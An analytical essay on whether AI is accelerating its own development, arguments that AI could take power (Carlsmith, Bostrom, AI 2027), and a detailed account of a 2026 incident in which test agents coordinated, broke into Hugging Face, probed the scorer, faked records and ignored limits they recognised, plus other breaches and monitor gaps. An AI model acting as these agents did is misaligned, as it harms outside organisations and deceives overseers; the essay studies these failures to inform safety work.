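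The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added more tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* already called the larger set "nearly saturated". When a model passes almost every task, researchers can't tell how long a task would have to be for it to fail half the time.

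Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This means some of the early growth overstates progress, but the same effect does not account for the later growth.

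In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance kept growing exponentially on some of them, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If AI can't tell which experiments are worth running, people have to keep choosing them, and the assumption that AI does all the research fails.

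Epoch's index doesn't have the same ceiling, because Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks. But most benchmarks test work that a program can mark, so the index can rise quickly while judgement improves slowly. A point on the index also has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so Cunningham and colleagues have to use a staff survey to convert points into productivity.

### How much AI research AI already does

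Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the study of GitHub developers found that progress does not increase in proportion to the amount of code. In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, which put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading work under supervision is still far from doing it alone.

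OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. Two papers are a small sample, but the results fit METR's finding that judgement is the weak point.

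The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to training data, the results of unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration, so either the pace changed quickly or the two were measuring different things.

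METR listed several reasons for doubt, including that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, including its tentative view that nothing would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months.

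The pace of AI progress could double even if the feedback loop can't sustain itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and assistants could have given a large one-off boost, as in the example of tools that make researchers 3.2 times as productive. Another doubling within a year or so, without a matching rise in chips and staff, would be much better evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

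### What different researchers expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI has begun to speed up science so much that people will struggle to keep up. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) cites AI's contributions to long-unsolved maths problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment.

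The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects more limited progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years and could automate much of the research on initial training in two or three. He thinks this will make models much cheaper but not "dramatically different in nature".

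A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September was closer to Clark's view. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that the paper cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

| Who | What they expect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI is starting to speed up science as a whole | Discoveries made with AI don't show that each one makes the next come faster |
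| The 22 researchers | AI might automate months of research by mid-2028 | Trends from checkable tasks may not extend to judgement |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop is too weak to sustain itself so far, but is getting stronger | Their estimate rests on a staff survey and old data |
| Lambert | Engineering gets much faster, but general superintelligence doesn't follow | Cheap experiments might turn up a better way of learning |
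| Naam | AI at real work stays far behind the benchmark forecasts | His figures come from OpenAI and Google, with little from Anthropic |
| Narayanan | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory remain even if research speeds up | AI companies and armies can act before the wider economy adapts |

Clark and Lambert agree that AI will do far more of the engineering, but disagree about whether enough engineering eventually produces a new kind of system. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, also by Lambert, lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement: models must keep improving themselves, each gain must lead to a larger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

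Lambert has good reason to expect diminishing returns from efficiency. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. His argument is weaker for new ideas, since he also expects AI to make experimenting much easier. Charlie O'Neill, the third researcher in Patel's discussion, thinks it depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip, which nobody knows.

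In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but is not very worried about it, because firms and laws would still take decades to adapt afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes slowly. That would be good news for most workers but less reassuring for security, because finding a way into a computer network is also easy to check, and a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to build safeguards.

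### Reality against "AI 2027"

People have compared the dated events in *AI 2027* with what has happened and reached opposite conclusions. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up in the autumn of 2026 puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up had risen from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 times within weeks, or about 1.9 times with unreleased models included. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

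Naam finds the opposite. He looked at the length of tasks in OpenAI's own research that the company's systems could complete with 80 percent success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Four months is a short period, but real research is a better test of the abilities the scenario requires than a benchmark is.

Both could be right, because Zvi is judging how fast a company improves its models and Naam is judging how much an AI system can do alone. A company can move faster with good AI assistants long before it can do without its researchers. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on both speed and autonomy, since its sharpest acceleration comes only after AI fully automates the research. If both are right, models are improving faster than the scenario predicted but can do less alone, and the pace may be hard to sustain unless autonomy catches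 up. Zvi and Naam also use different companies in their comparisons, which would be easier to reconcile if Anthropic published the kind of data on real tasks that OpenAI has released.

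## The argument that AI systems could take power

Faster AI research would leave people less time to react to a dangerous system, but it doesn't explain why a system would try to take power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed explanations, dividing the argument into six premises and assigning each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk among other causes. He thinks losing control of such a system would differ in kind from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to regain control.

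### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier premises were true.

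| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work as well |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training against power-seeking, together with limits on access, may be enough |
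| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | People may learn from smaller failures first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain even very costly failures |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

The third premise concerns only whether a system would seek power in the situations it will actually meet. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power under any conditions. But a system with slightly wrong goals could meet the premise's narrower standard if it had limited abilities, worked on short tasks and was closely monitored. A system that fails this standard could still seem good enough to release, perhaps because it hid its aims or because a less careful competitor was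 about to release something similar. Training can make this worse, since a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would detect.

The fifth premise is a much stronger claim than the fourth. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth is equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and societies have survived worse. But people could lose power without any one AI system ruling the world, just as the future of chimpanzees depends on humans though no single human rules them. In the sixth premise, Carlsmith worries about people losing power against their will. He thinks humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems by choice.

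### Why different goals could favour the same means

Few developers would deliberately give an AI system the goal of ruling people, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains how a system might seek power anyway. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals.

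The pi system can't calculate anything once people shut it down, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a system with a different goal would calculate fewer digits. More computers and money would help it calculate more. Much the same is true of a system built to cure a disease or run a factory. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a system would use. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as the extra checks don't conflict with its other goals.

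Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it, or find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of getting them. It also has to consider what happens if it tries to take power and fails. Suppose a system rates a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 30 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If cooperation were worth 99, the chance would have to be above 99 percent.

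These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rising chance of success could bring about Bostrom's treacherous turn. Monitoring could protect against this by lowering the chance of success. So could goals that people can largely satisfy, because a system with such goals would have little to gain from taking power.

### Whether arbitrary goals favour power

Bostrom's second thesis, which supports the fourth premise, has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail.

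He then tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Given any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has more than two options or a series of choices to make, she leans slightly towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that leave her more choices later.

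The last of these can look like seeking power. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most. She will wait nine times out of ten. But wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines offering her a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Her preference for later choices makes her more likely to choose roulette. He adds that a tendency can make an action more likely than the alternatives but still very unlikely.

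Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even the tendency to preserve goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't being irrational, because it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts probably can't support his case.

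The best reply to Gallow is that nobody will choose an AI system's goals at random. Companies want systems that can finish long projects, and most long projects go better with money, computers and uninterrupted work, so the goals of real systems are more likely than Sia's random ones to favour gaining resources. But companies also want systems that accept correction, and Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may simply want to do that task. His objection defeats the claim that catastrophe follows from the nature of intelligence alone, but it does not settle Carlsmith's third premise, which depends on what training produces.

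### How much the estimate can move

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5. He said he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. Unlike his earlier estimates, that figure has no 2070 deadline, so they aren't directly comparable. When he wrote it, he was about to join Anthropic to help design its models' character. He planned to accept shares in the company and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

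Small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises change the result a lot. Six premises at 90 percent each give a combined probability of 53 percent, while six at 50 percent give under 2 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

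Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he chose the numbers to be consistent with the first set.

People may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are easy or hard to keep safe. If they are easy, each of three premises has a 10 percent chance of being true, and if they are hard, each has a 90 percent chance. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the premises tend to be true together, so the chance that all three are true is about 36 percent. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to account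 for this, though he admits that it's hard to properly imagine all the earlier premises being true.

His first two premises also look stronger now than in 2021, because companies are openly competing to build capable agents. If both were certain and his other numbers stayed the same, his overall estimate would be about 10 percent.

### The story in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research, and each generation helps build the next. China steals one of the models, which makes the American government afraid to slow down. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as hundreds of thousands of copies. Its training rewarded it for succeeding and for appearing honest, and it doesn't share the company's goals. OpenBrain has Agent-4 work on its successor,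 which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In one ending, the committee fears losing its lead over China and carries on after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust and takes over more and more decisions. Robots quickly build factories. The American and Chinese AI systems agree to create a shared successor, which both governments believe will keep the peace. In 2030 this successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its plans.

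In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, finds that it has been deceiving people, and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to an older model and trains new ones whose reasoning people can read. These become superintelligent but stay under human control. The United States reaches a settlement with China, and most people become prosperous. But a small committee now controls the most powerful technology in history, which is also dangerous.

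The endings differ because people respond differently to a warning. Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. People can notice a problem without knowing how to fix it. More capable systems are better at predicting which bad behaviour people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. And some companies or countries may continue even when everyone knows the risk. As an example of an early warning that wasn't enough, he points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. But the United States built less nuclear power after serious accidents, and countries have largely refrained from cloning humans.

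The story is much less likely than the general argument because every added detail, such as the theft or the leak, would also have to happen. It still shows how people could receive clear evidence of misalignment and ignore it for what seemed a good reason.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI systems would almost certainly take power if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and they can't tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired.

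Some proponents of this argument compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes but produced people who use contraception and enjoy sugar-free sweeteners. They conclude that an AI system would end up with strange goals only loosely related to its training. Almost none of these goals would be best served by keeping people alive, since people use resources and might build a rival. In their view, a superintelligence would win any conflict with humans. Developers could test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods would then have to work the first time on a system that could, because no one would survive to learn from a failure.

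Gallow quotes an earlier conditional prediction by Yudkowsky that everyone dying is "the obvious thing that would happen". *The Problem* similarly argues that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but says that governments could still avert the catastrophe if they responded aggressively enough.

The probabilities Carlsmith gives his last four premises multiply to about 10 percent. To reach 95 percent, they would have to average nearly 99 percent. Part of the gap arises because Yudkowsky and Soares assume a far more capable system, which makes the fifth premise much easier to accept. The rest comes mainly from their view that training almost never produces goals compatible with human survival. The comparison with evolution makes this view plausible but can't establish it, because developers, unlike evolution, can plan, test a system, change its training and try again many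 times before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test still comes last, and their argument is strongest if abilities jump suddenly just before that test.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that AI will become so capable. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of research limits the rest, and that large increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in ability. These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, and they weaken *AI 2027* in particular. They matter less to Carlsmith's argument, which explicitly doesn't assume rapid self-improvement or a single dominant system. It requires systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, and AI could reach that level gradually.

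Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence because they think intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is larger than a person even if people disagree about whether to measure height or weight. This reply works for extreme cases, but it doesn't show that AI will get that far ahead of people, or that being far ahead would be enough to take power.

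### Whether control can break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that people can control AI without aligning it. This mostly counts against the third and fourth premises of the six-premise argument. If a misaligned system can't reach bank accounts, weapons or its own code, it may never be in a situation where seeking power makes sense. Carlsmith would then count it as safe in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore agree with him that perfect alignment is hard and still expect no takeover.

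Controls have to work at nearly every organisation that runs a dangerous system. Suppose 100 organisations run such systems, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its own under control for a year. If their failures are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one system escapes control that year. Carlsmith also expects safety measures to add expense or reduce performance, so careful organisations could fall behind careless ones unless governments or agreements hold everyone to the same rules.

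But to take power, an escaped system would still need money, computers and some way of acting in the physical world, while people and other AI systems tried to stop it. Carlsmith expects a world with such systems to have far better defences than the world of 2021, including AI systems that help people. He also warns against assuming that "better than human" means able to do anything.

*AI 2027* predicts that control will fail against increasingly superhuman systems, and it may be right about systems that far outclass every defender. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach looks much more promising for systems slightly better than the best humans, especially if defenders have AI systems of similar ability. How well their approach works therefore depends partly on how long AI stays at that level.

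### What the argument needs from the world

Even a very capable misaligned system could take power only if organisations used it where it could do serious damage, it had the physical resources it needed, and people failed to correct it in time.

If AI became deeply embedded infrastructure, it could provide all three. Carlsmith points out that an AI system could take over automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers. The system would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten those workers, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. With full automation, it may not even need to break in, because the owners of the infrastructure have already given it access.

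Embedded systems are also harder to correct, because organisations may no longer have the staff to work without them or the skill to notice their mistakes. A misaligned system could also behave well long after its release, until some other crisis weakened people's ability to respond. In the earlier example, all of this raises the chance that an attempt to take power would succeed, perhaps past the 30 percent at which the system has a reason to try.

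A takeover isn't inevitable, because an economy that ran on many different AI systems, each with narrow access, would be hard for any one of them to seize. But competing companies' models already make similar mistakes, and Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people do. In a joint Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* team says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that have been rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to being able to give that assurance.

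A takeover could also begin before most of the economy has changed. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains its position inside one company, where it writes the code and does the research, before the robot factories are built. Slow adoption elsewhere would still hinder a takeover later, since a system that controlled a data centre but had no robots would depend on people to supply electricity and replace broken chips.

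## What tests and incidents show about control

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The incident is the best-documented case of AI systems going beyond the limits people set, and it gives some support to both sides of the argument about takeover.

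### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through one particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with the safety group Redwood Research, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR infers what agents "believed" or "wanted" from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, so these words describe text and behaviour,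 not feelings.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers to the test. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the data the test asked for. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

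METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI system classified about 60 of them as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. METR had no time to check this classification carefully, so the proportions are rough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

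The agents recognized that the attack was not part of the test. One reasoned that it went beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. A few agents refused to take part. Others objected only to specific actions, such as emailing a researcher from a system they had broken into, which they vetoed as manipulative.

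METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

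### How people found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI incidentally erased the messages when it rebuilt the service. The people leading the repair did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

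Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July, 68 days after the first message, when a security alert led the company to investigate. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

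People found the attack and stopped it, which is some evidence of human control. But the victim stopped it first, and luck may have helped. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Nothing suggests that anyone did this to stop the attack.

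### Other incidents

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) adds that agents in training or testing got into the statistics reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and altered another organisation's database.

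In October, agents in an outside company's test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the test was meant to evaluate alignment.

These cases show that more than one developer has this problem, but they don't show how common it is, because companies rarely publish how many runs went well. One of the few available rates comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Institute's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 14 percent. The rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower, since few office tasks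 give an agent a reason to break into systems.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. When METR called for independent investigations, it had already documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Some of the increase in known incidents comes from better searching, so it can't show that the models are getting worse.

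### Evidence that safeguards work

Developers can train models to break rules less often. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. They then trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

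Even a thirtyfold improvement may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If it runs 1,000 agents independently and each has a 0.4 percent chance of taking a covert action, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one will. At the pre-training rate of 13 percent, this would be practically certain. The training therefore hardly changes the chance of having at least one such agent, but it cuts the expected number from 130 to 4. That is a large gain if each agent can do only a little harm alone. It helps less if agents can communicate, since one agent's request for help on 8 July was enough to start the main message board.

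After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Ordinary restrictions, in the form of the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it had in August, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used this same incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the result may overstate how well they work.

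No monitor was running on the tests that led to the attack. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate review, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only 75 to 94 percent of the company's internal agent activity involving its stronger models. The reviewers also found ways for agents to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it since.

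Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September, as "low". The company was judging its own product, and the rating would be more credible if outsiders with the same access had reached it independently.

### Faulty set-up and faulty goals

Some of what went wrong in July was in the test and some was in the agents.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
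| Many tasks had no solution | Set-up | 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| OpenAI left off its usual safeguards | Set-up | ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the behaviour more than a hundredfold |
| Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning | Set-up | OpenAI's later monitoring system flagged the activity when applied to the old records |
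| Training had rewarded cheating | Goals | Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model |
| Agents ignored limits they recognised | Goals | Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack |
| Agents adopted each other's aims | Goals | One agent dropped its objections after another posted "GO" |

The agents attacked because their goals were flawed and the set-up allowed it. Better isolation alone might have prevented the attack, since the same agents would have had no way out. Better goals alone might also have prevented it, because the agents would have reported that the task was broken and stopped. OpenAI is now training its models to do that, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

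The set-up is only partly to blame. A company can fix a badly built test in a few weeks, but organisations will go on assigning impossible tasks, leaving credentials exposed and granting too much access as they give agents more work. An agent is not safe enough to run much infrastructure if it behaves well only when nobody has made such a mistake.

An agent's goals can be faulty in a narrow way. These agents gave too much weight to their scores and to helping each other. That counts as misalignment, because neither OpenAI nor its users wanted it, but it is very different from seeking power over people.

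### What each side can infer

People who fear a takeover can point out that agents acted against real organisations, in ways no human had directed, to achieve a goal. The agents also sought resources for general use. Of the 100 that METR examined, 66 gave an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials as one reason for joining. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behaviour. The attack also resembles his example of a system that keeps checking how many paperclips it has made, because the agents already had what they needed for full marks and attacked another company to make sure their answers would count.

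It also weakens the hope that harmless goals will produce harmless behaviour. Gallow argued that a system trained for a task may simply want to do that task. These agents did try to pass their tests, which is a very modest goal, but when a task was impossible, that goal led them to break rules.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a stronger conclusion in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Carlsmith's warning that visible failures could become rarer is a reason to take her claim seriously. The agents in July put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries. The faked entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, and more careful ones would have been harder to find.

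The evidence for a lasting aim to hold power is much weaker. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to fooling the scorer or getting past automatic security checks. Some agents also gave up their own runs to carry out experiments for the group, which would be unexpected from a system determined to keep running. But many of these agents thought they had already failed their tasks, so they had little to lose. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

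The evidence of a lasting aim would be stronger if an agent kept seeking access after its task was over, or did so in many unrelated tasks where access brought no reward. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The attack therefore does not settle whether they had a lasting aim. It also shows that a system could do serious damage without one, so people need to control such systems either way.

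Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably treat the attack as support for their approach, since it happened where OpenAI had relaxed the kind of controls they recommend. Limited access and constant monitoring might well have stopped it. But such controls help only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to encourage caution, yet OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, had not applied its own monitoring to some of its riskiest tests.

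The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal instructions suggests that the misbehaviour depended heavily on circumstances and was not a fixed aim. But a system that behaves well under its usual rules and badly without them also fits Bostrom's treacherous turn, although the agents' reasoning shows no sign that they had been waiting for a chance.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a second escape

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires people to fail to correct dangerous systems in time, so how developers responded to these incidents is also evidence. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and announced the pause on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while some other research continued. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according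 to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI staff now also have to pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July the agents took about a day to get from their first way into Hugging Face's servers to wide access, so a pause after 30 minutes would probably have come early enough to prevent that. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, so a rival that skipped it could run more agents for the same money.

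These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It found no route to the internet that agents could exploit trivially without being detected by its monitors. That is encouraging, but it does not rule out routes that take more effort.

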